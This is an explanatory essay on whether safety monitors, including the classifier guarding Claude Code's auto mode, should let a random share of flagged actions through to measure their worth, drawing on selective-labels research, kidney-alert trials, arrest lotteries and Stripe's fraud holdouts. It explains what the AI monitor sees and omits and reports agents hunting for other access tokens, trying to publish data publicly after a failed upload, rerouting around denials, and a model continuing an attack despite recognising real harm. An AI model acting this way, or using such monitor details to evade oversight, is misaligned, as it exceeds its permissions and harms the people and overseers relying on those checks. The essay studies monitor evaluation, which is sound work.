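# Should a Safety Monitor Ever Deliberately Let Flagged Actions Through?

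## What a safety monitor does and what its records leave out

A safety monitor is a system, automated or human, that inspects proposed or completed actions and flags those it judges risky. Banks use them to check card payments. AI companies now place them between AI agents (language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer) and the machines the agents work on. Many monitors block everything they flag. This protects people when the flag is right, but nobody finds out what the blocked actions would have done, so an operator cannot tell from the monitor's records alone how much harm it prevents.

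One remedy is for the operator to let a small, randomly chosen share of flagged actions proceed and compare their results with those of the blocked ones. The chosen actions form a randomized holdout, and letting one of them proceed is called a release. Some payment companies already release a small share of the transactions that their fraud filters would refuse. The practice is contentious because some releases will do harm that the operator could have stopped, possibly to people who never agreed to take part. To weigh that harm against the information gained, the operator needs a definition of what a monitor is worth, which the usual accuracy figures do not supply.

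### From a proposed action to a block

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a directory. The monitor receives the command and some context, such as the user's request, and scores how risky the action looks. If the score is below a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor flags the action, and the system blocks it, holds it until a person decides, or allows it and queues it for later review, depending on which response the operator has chosen. Holding an action requires an available person, and later review is suitable only if the damage can still be undone. Some monitors output only yes or no, which amounts to a threshold fixed inside the model.

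Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a blocking monitor. The agent reads and edits files, runs shell commands and accesses the network on a programmer's behalf. In manual mode, it asks the programmer before taking most of these steps. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews them instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for individual and team subscribers from August 14, 2026.

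Anthropic's documentation for permission modes describes a fixed order of checks in which only some actions reach the classifier. The user's own rules (always allow this command, never allow that one) come first and settle most matching actions. Reading files and editing files inside the working directory then go ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected locations. Nearly all remaining actions, mainly shell commands and network requests, go to the classifier. The many actions it blocks by default include production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, sending sensitive data to outside addresses, and force pushes, which overwrite the history of a shared code repository.

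The classifier deliberately sees only the user's messages, the project's standing instructions, and the agent's tool calls, which are the commands it wants to run, except for read-only lookups. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the agent's own prose is left out because it might contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action, and the files and web pages it has read are left out because they might contain an attacker's instructions. As a result, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up. In Anthropic's design, a fast filter first answers yes or no, leaning toward blocking. The model reviews the same material again with written reasoning only if the filter flags the action. This second pass clears most false alarms but lets a few more dangerous actions through.

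When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives a reason, which in most sessions is the name of the rule that matched, and continues with the task. Anthropic includes an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. The user sees a notification and can approve the action from a list of recent blocks, which lets Claude retry it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, nobody can give approval, so the action stays blocked and the agent keeps working. Claude Code also denies an action when the check returns no verdict, for instance after a timeout. Such a denial looks like a block, but it should not be counted as a flag, because the classifier has not judged the action risky.

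Anthropic responds more severely to some flags in its own model testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call, ends the whole task and alerts a human. The company has also run monitors over transcripts of finished evaluations. The same flag can have quite different consequences depending on whether it ends the task or nudges the agent toward another path.

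### Precision, recall and wrong blocks

Suppose 50,000 actions reach a monitor in a day. The counts below are invented. "Harmful" means the action would do damage if it ran and nothing else prevented the damage.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and blocked | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| Allowed | 100 | 48,900 | 49,000 |
| Total | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged actions that are harmful, which here is 400 of 1,000, or 40%. Recall is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, which is 400 of 500, or 80%. The 600 harmless actions in the top row are wrong blocks, or false positives. They are only 1.2% of all harmless actions but outnumber the correct blocks because harmless actions are about a hundred times as common as harmful ones. A low false-positive rate, such as the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode on its own employees'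 traffic, is therefore little guide to precision unless one also knows how rare harmful actions are.

An operator can fill in this table's row for allowed actions from what happens when they run, since their damage can come to light, though sometimes late. Blocked actions never run, so someone has to judge how to split them into 400 and 600.

### Why the outcomes are missing

Researchers call this gap the selective labels problem, in which an outcome is observed only for the cases that a decision-maker allowed to proceed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its example. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for a hearing only if the judge releases the defendant. Judges do not release defendants at random, so figures for those released do not carry over to those in jail. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the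 decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the general difficulty that evaluation data come from the same decision system one hopes to improve.

De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the problem as a difference between two probabilities. The goal is to estimate P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome Y given the known facts X of a case. The records yield only P(Y | X, D = 1), the same probability among cases where the decision D allowed the outcome to be observed. A common correction is inverse probability weighting, which weights each observed case by one divided by its probability of being observed. If one in ten similar defendants is released, each released defendant counts as ten. The correction fails when no cases of a given kind are ever observed, because there is nothing to weight. De-Arteaga and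 colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail.

When a monitor blocks every action above a fixed threshold, the outcomes of flagged actions have no chance of being observed. Lakkaraju and colleagues use disagreement among judges to study a similar problem, since a defendant whom one judge would detain may be released by another. One classifier applying one rule produces little of this variation. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) describes similar trouble in medicine, where sharp criteria for ordering a laboratory test leave gaps in the data. Even when the probability of observation is above zero, a small one makes weighted estimates noisy. The variance grows with 1/(η(1 − η)), where η is the lowest probability of observation in the data. This factor is 4 when η is one half and about 101 when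 η is one in a hundred.

Some analysts fill in missing outcomes with an assumption. Chang and Wiens discuss medical data sets that record untested patients as healthy. Doctors test women less often than men for heart disease, so a model that learns from such records may recommend fewer tests for women. A report on a monitor makes the opposite assumption when it counts every blocked action as a harm prevented. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes can overstate performance where it matters most, for example if the people whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended.

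De-Arteaga and colleagues propose the more careful assumption that where experts almost always agree, their verdict can replace the missing outcome. This works if the experts agree because of their expertise, but the researchers leave open what to do when experts share a misconception. The equivalent for a monitor is to have human reviewers judge the blocked actions.

### Was the flag correct, and what would have happened?

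Reviewers can often tell whether a flag was correct. Anthropic describes an incident in which someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a cloud role with full administrative control. Reviewers can justify the block by comparing the recorded request and command, but they cannot tell from those how much harm it prevented. Without the block, the role might have sat unused until an administrator noticed it, or an intruder might have exploited it a year later.

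*One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a paper on checking AI agents while they run, separates an attempt from its effect, so a rejected request belongs in the audit trail but not in the sequence of completed effects. Reviewers of blocked actions can see what the agent attempted, but what would have happened depends on circumstances that the log may not contain. Another safeguard might have stopped the action, or the agent might have noticed its mistake and reversed it. Whatever the agent does after the block may also be better or worse than the action the monitor stopped.

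Agents sometimes pull back on their own. Anthropic's assessment of incidents in which Claude models took offensive actions against real systems during cybersecurity exercises reports that the models tried to stop the task in some cases. But in a follow-up test, the company altered one transcript to include stronger signs that the target was real, and Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Someone who saw only a single blocked command from such a session would have had little basis for predicting whether the model would stop or continue.

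A more accurate risk score also does not show whether intervening is better than letting the agent continue. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) define the advantage of intervening at a given point in an agent's run as the expected utility of intervening minus the expected utility of letting the agent continue. A failure score describes only what happens if the agent continues. To compare the options, they restored simulated household tasks to the same point and tried each option from there. Where the failure score exceeded 0.7, handing the task to an expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, and the score did not separate the two groups. They also recalibrated a confidence score so that its probabilities matched observed frequencies. This reduced its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions based on it.

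### Counterfactual value

The counterfactual value of a monitor is the harm and cost that would have occurred without it, minus the harm and cost that occur with it. Summed over the flagged actions i, it is

V = Σᵢ [ Hᵢ(allow) − Hᵢ(block) − Wᵢ ]

Hᵢ(allow) is the harm that follows if action i goes ahead with all other safeguards in place. Hᵢ(block) is the harm that follows if the monitor blocks it, including any damage the agent then does by another route. Wᵢ is the loss from a wrong block, such as wasted time or abandoned work, and is zero when the block was correct. For any action, an operator can observe at most one of the two harms. If the monitor blocks everything it flags, the operator doesn't observe Hᵢ(allow) for any term in the sum.

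Return to the monitor with 1,000 blocks a day, of which 400 are correct and 600 wrong. Let a harmful action that takes effect cost five hours of repair work, and let a wrong block waste fifteen minutes, so that the wrong blocks cost 150 hours a day. The same monitor can then have very different values in different surroundings:

| Surroundings | Harm if allowed (hours) | Harm if blocked (hours) | Cost of wrong blocks (hours) | Value (hours) |
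|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else would stop the 400 harmful actions | 2,000 | 0 | 150 | +1,850 |
| Other safeguards would stop 340 of them | 300 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Other safeguards would stop 380 of them | 100 | 50 | 150 | −100 |

In the lower two rows, agents cause the same damage by another route after half of the blocks that mattered. Every row has 40% precision, 80% recall and the same number of blocks per day. The monitor breaks even when a correct block averts an average of 0.375 hours of harm, or about 22 minutes. In general, the monitor's value is positive when πa > (1 − π)w, where π is the precision, a is the average harm averted per correct block, and w is the average loss per wrong block.

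An average can hide how much the result depends on one rare block. Suppose that once in thirty days the monitor in the bottom row stops a deletion that would have caused a loss of 5,000 hours. That adds about 167 hours a day and turns the daily loss of 100 hours into a gain of 67. The month's log would contain 30,000 blocks, and that one would determine whether the monitor saved or lost time overall.

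Negative values do occur in experiments, even with monitors that predict well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, ran AI agents on the same tasks with and without a critic, a small model that predicts failure partway through a run and then undoes the last step or adds a warning. The critic's AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random failing run above a random successful one, was 0.94. On question-answering tasks it still cut one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues explain such results with a short formula:

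change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

Here p is the share of runs that fail without the critic, r is the share of those failures that the interruption rescues, and d is the share of successful runs that it ruins. Estimates from a pilot on simulated household tasks were 89% for p, 12% for r and 56% for d, which imply a gain of about 4.5 percentage points in the success rate. With the same r and d, an agent that fails only half the time would lose 22 points.

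Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, found a similarly narrow margin for simulated robot arms. Their basic response to an alarm is to stop and reset. Stopping a doomed attempt early saves time, while a false alarm costs a reset and a fresh attempt. Setting the savings equal to the costs gives a break-even false-alarm rate:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × [d · c · (T − t)] / E

In this formula, p is the share of attempts that fail, d is the share of failures that trigger an alarm, c is the cost of one time step, T − t is the number of steps that an alarm saves, and E is the extra cost of a false alarm. In one setting, 13.7% of attempts failed and the monitor caught 88% of those failures, but on average only at step 133 of 220. To be worth using, it could raise false alarms on at most 1.01% of successful attempts, but it raised them on 7.25%. Across the real monitors in the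 study, results were favorable on conventional measures of detection and timing in 61 of 75 comparisons. The monitors did not beat never intervening in any of the 15 comparisons based on cost.

These results concern failed tasks, where the loss is mostly time. A leaked password or a deleted database does much more harm than a reset, so more wrong blocks may well be acceptable from a safety monitor than from a robot's failure detector. In both cases, the alarm needs to be evaluated together with the response. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) likewise recommends judging a coding agent's alarms by whether the actions they trigger fix the failure, and comparing those actions at equal numbers of attempts, since an agent that gets a second try will sometimes succeed by luck.

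### Action, session or deployment

The formula for V adds up separate actions. Whether this is valid depends on how far the effects of a block spread, and three situations make it doubtful.

A monitor's records leave out whether a second safeguard would have caught the action anyway. Suppose the classifier blocks a force push to a branch whose hosting service rejects force pushes. According to Anthropic's documentation, the remote repository's own branch protection still applies in auto mode. Allowing the action would then do close to zero harm, so the block prevents almost no harm even if the flag is correct. Comparing single actions accounts for this as long as the other safeguard stays on during the comparison. But the comparison gives only a marginal value, and marginal values can't be added together to get the safeguards' combined value. If two safeguards each catch the same 400 actions,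 each adds nothing while the other is on, but an operator who removed both on that evidence would let all 400 through.

The second safeguard can also be the same monitor reviewing a later action. Anthropic describes an agent that hit an authentication error and began searching configuration files for other access tokens. If the classifier had allowed the search, it could still have reviewed the command that used a token. An experiment that releases one action at a time and keeps every later check in place could therefore find almost no harm at any step, even though the session depends on the monitor. Measuring the value of the monitor as a whole requires comparing sessions that have it with sessions that do not.

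The session is also the right unit when a blocked agent reaches the same result by another route. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran twelve coding agents on 89 tasks under restrictions on network access, files and privileges, which the agents saw only as ordinary errors. After a denial, some agents retried, some rerouted and some gave up. On some tasks, agents found another way to succeed when the standard solution no longer worked. The goals in this benchmark were legitimate, so rerouting counted as success, but an agent with a harmful plan could reroute in the same way. The restrictions also led to failures well after the denial, when runs timed out or ended with a wrong solution. Under the strictest policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the cost per task rose by 16% to 167%.

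Sometimes the new route is worse than the old one. In another incident that Anthropic describes, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked that attempt. An ordinary failure prompted it, but a wrong block could lead to the same fallback, in which case blocking the original upload would do more harm than allowing it.

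Rerouting and retrying also distort the count. If an agent attempts one deletion in five slightly different forms, the monitor blocks it five times, and adding up the five values of Hᵢ(allow) counts the same prevented loss five times. Some monitors inflate the count further. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* describes a fail-stop design that rejects every request after the first violation, including valid ones. Following each session from its first flag to its end and counting its total harm once avoids both errors.

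In the remaining situation, which is the hardest to measure, the monitor's presence changes behavior even when it flags nothing. *AgentGuard* (Dai and Wang, 2026) shows how much behavior can change without any actions being blocked. Dai and Wang gave a coding agent written rules drawn from past failures, added only as text in the model's input. Each of 100 tasks included a step designed to provoke bad behavior, and the agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without. The share of runs with abnormal behavior fell from 69.0% without the rules to 26.7% with them. Reviewers credited the rules with a safety gain in 129 of the 300 guided runs, saw no effect in 139 and found an adverse effect in 32, mostly legitimate work left undone. The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules, so their attributions call for some caution, but the gap in abnormal behavior is large.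 An agent that learns a monitor's rules from the reasons attached to its blocks might change in a similar way. A sum over flagged actions would miss this change, but a comparison of whole sessions would detect it if each session started fresh, as Dai and Wang's did.

People also adapt to the monitor, and their habits carry over between sessions. Auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, and Anthropic says it lets Claude work alone for longer. The company reports that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). The teams that adopted it may have been busier to begin with, so this is weak evidence that auto mode caused the increase. If the effect is real, the monitor has changed how many actions agents take and how closely people watch them, even in sessions with no flags. Switching the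 monitor off for randomly chosen sessions would miss part of this effect, because users would bring the habits they had formed with it on. Measuring the full effect requires comparing deployments, meaning whole teams or companies, with and without the monitor. An operator with 10,000 sessions a day may have only a few dozen teams to compare, and those teams will already differ in many ways.

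## When warnings and arrests were withheld at random

Hospitals and police departments have run experiments that come close to a randomized holdout. After a person or system flagged a danger, a protective response was randomly given or withheld. These trials tested whether a safeguard with accurate flags does any good for patients and victims of violence.

### Kidney alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of the kidneys' ability to filter the blood. Doctors often miss it because it causes no symptoms of its own, but a routine blood test for creatinine, a waste product, detects it. About 15% of hospital patients develop it, and their risk of dying there is nearly ten times higher than that of other patients. Many hospitals therefore program their record systems to warn staff when a patient's creatinine rises.

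Perry Wilson, an American kidney specialist, led the first randomized trial of these alerts, published in 2015. Sykes, Nipah and colleagues (2017) report in *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* that the system paged a clinician and a pharmacist about 1,201 patients, while another 1,192 received usual care. The alerts did not reduce deaths, dialysis or the worsening of kidney injury. The odds ratio for death was 1.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.81 to 1.68, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit or a considerable harm. According to *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for children's kidney specialists, doctors ordered similar numbers of creatinine tests and kidney consultations for both groups, so the alerts may have failed because they did not change how doctors treated patients.

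Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, tested a more insistent alert in six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. When a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's chart, a window popped up offering a set of low-risk tests. For patients in the comparison group, the software logged a silent alert that no clinician saw. Of the 6,030 patients, 21.3% of those with visible alerts and 20.9% of those without had worsening kidney injury, went on dialysis or died within 14 days. Laboratory errors led the software to flag 11 patients who did not have kidney injury, so its precision was about 99.8%. Staff responded slightly to the alerts, ordering an intravenous fluid drip within a day for 38.4% of patients with visible alerts and 34.8% of those without.

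A trial in Nanjing makes it harder to blame inattentive staff when alerts fail to help patients. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, sent messages with general treatment advice to clinicians' phones. Within two days, 82.6% of patients in the alert group received new intravenous fluids, compared with 61.8% in the usual care group. Within three days, 5.0% received anti-inflammatory painkillers that can damage the kidneys, compared with 11.0%. Kidney function was still no better. In the alert group, 19.9% of patients died in the hospital, compared with 17.7% with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After the system randomized 4,536 patients, the researchers excluded more than half for not meeting the entry criteria, which weakens the trial because such exclusions can make the groups less alike. But the result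 suggests that an accurate alert can change what doctors do without helping the patient, if the treatments it prompts do not work well enough.

*Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients, six of them randomized trials. In the studies that reported deaths, 15.7% of patients with alerts died, compared with 16.7% of those without. The pooled risk ratio was 0.96, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.03, and a further analysis indicated that a 10% reduction in mortality was unlikely. Patients with alerts were 16% more likely to receive dialysis, which could mean overtreatment or timely treatment. Chen and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low.

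### Deaths at two hospitals

The overall result of the six-hospital trial obscured a higher death rate among patients with alerts at the two non-teaching hospitals. Of the 765 patients treated there, 59 of the 379 with alerts died within 14 days (15.6%), compared with 33 of the 386 without alerts (8.6%).

The excess of deaths among alerted patients at the non-teaching hospitals needs cautious interpretation. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare the hospitals, but they divided them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the data. Six hospitals can be grouped in many ways, and some grouping will often show a striking gap by chance. Only two were non-teaching, so the difference could also reflect anything else that set those two apart. Because 8.9% of patients died in both arms of the whole trial, an excess of deaths among alerted patients at some hospitals had to be offset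 by a shortfall at the others. At the teaching hospitals, about 7.9% of patients with alerts died, compared with 9.0% of those without. If the excess is read as harm, the shortfall might be a benefit, though it is small enough to be chance.

Other evidence makes the excess deaths hard to dismiss. If alerts had no effect, a single planned comparison would show a gap this large only about three times in a thousand. Adjusting for differences between the patients reduced the relative risk of death from 1.82 to 1.58, but the confidence interval still excluded 1. In the two years before the trial, 8.6% of similar patients at those hospitals died, the same share as among the trial patients without alerts. Wilson and colleagues looked for a cause in extra fluids, drug exposures and the burden of other alerts, and found none. They call the result "hypothesis generating".

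The finding also bears on the decision to enroll patients without their informed consent. Two ethics boards approved the trial as a minimal-risk study and waived consent. The investigators expected the alert to have little effect on patients' welfare, and asking for consent would have told the comparison group about the diagnosis the trial was withholding from their doctors. Wilson and colleagues later wrote that "the assumption of minimal risk proved incorrect". That claim is too strong for a hypothesis-generating result. A safer conclusion is that the assumption had little evidence behind it and that the trial did not rule out a serious risk.

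If the risk was real, the patients who went without the safeguard were better off than those who received it. Hospitals that showed similar alerts to everyone exposed all their patients to the same possible harm and had no comparison group to reveal it. The trial was also poorly placed to catch the problem early. An independent safety board reviewed the data four times, but its analyses combined all six hospitals, which diluted any excess at the two small ones. The Nanjing trial, which began in 2019, also enrolled patients without consent on the grounds that the risk was minimal.

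### Why before-and-after studies looked better

Many hospitals have compared their patients' outcomes before and after switching on the alerts. Li and colleagues found that seven of ten non-randomized studies reported benefits for patients. Sykes and colleagues describe a Liverpool project in which deaths in the hospital fell by 23.2%. But the hospital had also introduced specialist nurses, staff education and a care bundle (a checklist of treatments to carry out together), so the fall is weak evidence for the effect of the alert alone.

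Comparing a hospital's results before and after it introduces alerts can mislead, because its patients change even if nothing else does. Atia, Evison and colleagues (2023), in *Does acute kidney injury alerting improve patient outcomes?*, studied 17,433 patients at a Birmingham hospital in the two years before and two years after alerts began in 2015. The share whose kidney injury was already at the most severe stage when first detected fell from 8.9% to 5.0%. To allow for such differences, they paired patients from the two periods who had similar recorded characteristics. Among the pairs, deaths during the hospital stay fell from 15.5% to 14.2%. Pairing can't correct for unrecorded differences, however, and by 90 days after the alert the gap had narrowed, with deaths at 24.4% in the earlier period and 23.5% in the later one, a difference that could be due to chance.

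An alert can also change which patients the hospital counts. Suppose 1,000 patients have recorded kidney injury in the year before the alert and 160 of them die, a rate of 16%. The next year, staff test more often and find 200 more patients with mild injury, four of whom die. The death rate drops to 164 in 1,200, or 13.7%, even if the alert saved nobody. *Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a before-and-after study at a South American hospital, acknowledges that more mild cases may have contributed to its lower mortality after the alert. A randomized trial avoids this problem because the same software identifies patients for both groups before they are randomly assigned.

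Randomizing individual patients can make an alert look less useful than it is, because doctors who learn from the alerts to watch creatinine more closely may also treat patients in the silent group better. A programmer who carries habits from monitored sessions into unmonitored ones would cause the same problem. Wilson and colleagues found no sign that the effect changed as their trial went on. They also cite a British trial that avoided much of the problem by introducing the intervention at whole hospitals in stages, in random order. Across 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, hospital stays became shorter but mortality did not change.

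Chen and colleagues found that randomized and non-randomized studies differed significantly in the effect of alerts on whether kidney injury progressed to a worse stage, but not in the effect on mortality. In the matched Birmingham data, progression fell from 18.4% to 14.8% after alerts began, whereas in the six-hospital trial it was 15.9% with alerts and 15.5% without. Similarly, an operator who switches on a monitor and sees incidents fall can't be sure the monitor was the cause, because the agents, their tasks and the other safeguards may also have changed.

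### Arrests decided by lottery

A patient with a kidney alert is both the person flagged and the person at risk, but in a domestic violence call, police flag a suspect and the danger falls mainly on the victim. *The Minneapolis Domestic Violence Experiment* (Sherman and Berk, 1984) reports a trial in which a lottery determined how police handled the suspect. At the time, some psychologists wanted officers to mediate, many women's groups wanted arrests, and police traditionally did as little as possible.

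The trial covered minor assaults and excluded cases with severe injuries. Officers carried a pad of color-coded forms in random order, and the top form determined whether they were to arrest the suspect, give advice or send the suspect away for eight hours. They could depart from the assigned response in some situations, such as when the suspect attacked them or the victim kept demanding an arrest. They reported 314 cases between March 1981 and August 1982. Sherman and Berk then tracked repeat violence for six months, using police records for all the cases and interviews with 161 victims. The percentages are approximate because they come from a statistical model.

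| Assigned response | Cases | Repeat violence in police records | Repeat violence in victim interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrest | 92 | 10% | 19% |
| Advice | 108 | 19% | 37% |
| Sending the suspect away | 114 | 24% | 33% |

If arrest would have held every suspect to the 10% rate, the lottery led to roughly 25 more suspects with recorded repeat violence than arresting everyone would have. But police at the time did not arrest everyone. Sherman and Berk cite observations from three other cities in 1966, where police made arrests in 17% of violent misdemeanors. In the experiment, 43% of cases ended in arrest, so the lottery may well have protected more victims than ordinary practice did. If a monitor already blocks everything it flags, however, a randomized holdout can only reduce protection.

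The lottery was also risky for those who authorized it. The Police Executive Research Forum (2023), an American police organization, notes that the police chief, Anthony Bouza, could have lost his job if a case had gone badly and the public had learned that police had chosen the response at random.

The experiment had flaws. Officers could see the next form, so they could have left out cases in which they disliked the assigned response, though Sherman and Berk saw little reason to think that they did. Fewer than half of the victims completed all the interviews. Sherman and Berk warned that arrest might make matters worse for some kinds of suspects, and that it would be premature for states to require arrest in every such case. Policy still changed before the evidence was settled. Minneapolis changed its own rules in 1984. In a later survey of police departments in 117 cities, which Sherman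 and Cohn reported in *The Impact of Research on Legal Policy*, more than a third of respondents said the experiment had influenced their department's rules. Many states eventually made arrest mandatory.

Five more cities ran similar experiments, in which officers had to report that a case qualified before they learned the assigned response. Maxwell, Garner and Fagan (2001) report in *The Effects of Arrest on Intimate Partner Violence* that an early review of all six experiments found more repeat offending after arrest in three and less in the other three. Maxwell and colleagues then pooled 4,032 cases from the five later experiments, using the same definitions for all of them. By the victims' accounts, about 36% of suspects assigned to arrest offended again, compared with 48% of the others. Police records showed reductions of only 4% to 10%, none of them statistically significant. Victims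 were interviewed in only some of the cases, so neither measure is conclusive, but together they suggest a modest benefit that no single city's experiment could have established.

The longest follow-up raises the possibility that arresting suspects increased their victims' risk of death. In Milwaukee, one of the five cities, the lottery had assigned the partners of 754 victims to arrest and the partners of 371 to a warning, after which police usually left the couple together. Neither victims nor suspects gave consent, though the city council and an ethics board had approved the experiment. Sherman and Harris (2014), in *Increased death rates of domestic violence victims from arresting vs. warning suspects*, searched death records 23 years later and found that 9.3% of victims in the arrest group had died, compared with 5.7% in the warning group. Only three of the 91 deaths were homicides,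 and most were from heart disease and other illnesses.

Sherman and Harris suggest that seeing a partner arrested may cause lasting stress, but they have no measurements of stress. They had not predicted the result, and the confidence interval for the risk ratio, from 1.02 to 2.63, only just excludes no effect. The risk increased by 98% among Black victims and 9% among white victims, which they present as a racially unequal effect of arrest. But the interval for white victims runs from a halving of the risk to more than a doubling, so it includes the increase estimated for Black victims, and it remains unclear whether the effect differed between the groups. Follow-ups in other cities would be needed to show whether arrest shortened victims' lives, but the Milwaukee result is a reason to doubt that six months of data on repeat violence capture all the effects of a protective response on the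 person it is meant to protect.

### From an alert to a block

The kidney trials are indirect evidence about a monitor that blocks actions, because an alert only informs a clinician, who may ignore it, already know about the problem, or respond with a treatment that doesn't work. In the six-hospital trial, staff recorded the diagnosis for 63% of patients even without a visible alert. A monitor that blocks a command to delete a database stops that deletion without anyone having to respond, even if the agent later finds another route.

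Arrest is closer to a block because it physically interrupts what the suspect is doing. But police arrive after the assault, and the experiments measured whether arrest prevented later assaults. A monitor blocks a flagged action before it does any harm.

The difference matters most in the cases where an experiment withholds protection. A kidney patient without an alert still has doctors and routine blood tests, so there is a fair chance that someone will notice the problem. When an operator releases a flagged deletion, the command runs unless another safeguard stops it. The ethics boards could regard a missing alert as ordinary care, but an operator can't regard a released action as ordinary practice without first knowing what other safeguards could prevent the damage.

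## How fraud detection lets some blocked payments through

Payment companies routinely let some flagged transactions through. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Michael Manapat, who managed a product group at Stripe, explains how the company came to do this. Stripe processes online card payments for other businesses and screens those payments for fraud with a product called Radar.

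In a typical fraud, a thief buys stolen card numbers for $5 to $20 each, orders a television with one of them, and resells the television. When the cardholder disputes the charge, the payment processor takes the money back from the shop, which has already shipped the television. This is called a chargeback. Stripe's Radar model scores each payment for its risk of a chargeback, and Stripe blocks payments with high scores.

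### Why the retrained model looked worse

In Manapat's account, Stripe trains a model at the end of 2013 on payments from January to September and tests it on payments from October. It leaves out November and December because cardholders may take two months to notice a fraudulent charge. The test results look good, so Stripe starts blocking every payment that scores above 50. A year later, it trains a new model the same way on 2014 data. The new model does much worse, both in testing and later in use.

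The drop occurred because the first model had been blocking fraud all year. Blocked payments have no outcomes, so they were missing from the 2014 data, along with most of the fraud that a model could easily recognize. Stripe trained and tested the second model on the payments that remained. The first model would probably have done badly on the same test, since the payments it was best at catching were not in it. Manapat accepts that criminals change their methods, but not that this could cause such a large drop.

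Without these outcomes, Stripe also couldn't advise a shop that complained about wrongly blocked payments. Raising the cutoff from 50 to 70 would let more good customers through, but nobody knew how much more fraud it would allow, because no payment in that range had gone ahead. To evaluate the current model, change the cutoff or train a replacement, Stripe needed to estimate how its payments would turn out if it blocked none of them.

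### Releasing one flagged payment in twenty

Stripe's first remedy was to give every payment that scored above 50 a 5% chance of going ahead. Manapat illustrates the arithmetic with invented numbers for a million payments:

| Score | Payments | Allowed to proceed | Found legitimate | Found fraudulent | Estimated total fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or below | 900,000 | 900,000 | 890,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
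| Above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision was 80%. Since one in 20 flagged payments was released at random, those 4,000 frauds imply about 80,000 among all flagged payments. The model missed another 10,000 frauds, so it flagged about 80,000 of 90,000, a recall of 89%.

With 5,000 random releases, the 95% margin of error on precision is only about 1.1 percentage points. But to get these estimates, Stripe let through 4,000 frauds it could have stopped. At an assumed loss of $100 each, they would cost $400,000.

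Stripe uses the same weights to train the next model. Each released payment counts 20 times and each payment that scored 50 or below counts once, so obvious fraud makes up roughly its original share of the training data. Stripe weights the test data the same way.

Fraud is much rarer in practice than in Manapat's example. Stripe's *How we built it* says around 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent and reports that Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. If that fraud rate covers all attempted payments, a million payments would include about 1,000 frauds, and Radar would wrongly block about 1,000 legitimate ones. Precision would then be at most about 50%, even if Radar caught every fraud.

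### A budget for deliberate fraud

Letting through a flat 5% of blocked payments loses much of the money on payments that are almost certainly fraudulent. There is far less doubt about the outcome at a score of 100 than at 51, so Stripe made the release probability fall as the score rises. It lets through the largest share of payments just above the cutoff, smaller shares at 60 and 80, and perhaps one in 1,000 or 10,000 at 100.

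Manapat suggests treating this as a budget, with a company's risk team deliberately allowing, say, $10,000 of fraud a month. If each fraud again costs $100, the budget covers 100 frauds. If half of the payments just above the cutoff are fraudulent, the company can release about 200 of them. If 99% of the payments scoring near 100 are fraudulent, it can release only 101 of those, and nearly all of them would just confirm the score.

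When release probabilities differ, each payment that went ahead must be weighted by the inverse of its own probability of being let through, rather than by a single weight of 20. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) traces this method to Horvitz and Thompson in 1952. The following table is adapted from Manapat's.

| Payment | Score | Chance of going ahead | Result of the draw | Outcome | Weight |
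|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | Allowed | Legitimate | 1 |
| B | 45 | 1 | Allowed | Fraud | 1 |
| C | 55 | 0.30 | Blocked | Unknown | none |
| D | 60 | 0.25 | Released | Legitimate | 4 |
| E | 65 | 0.20 | Released | Fraud | 5 |

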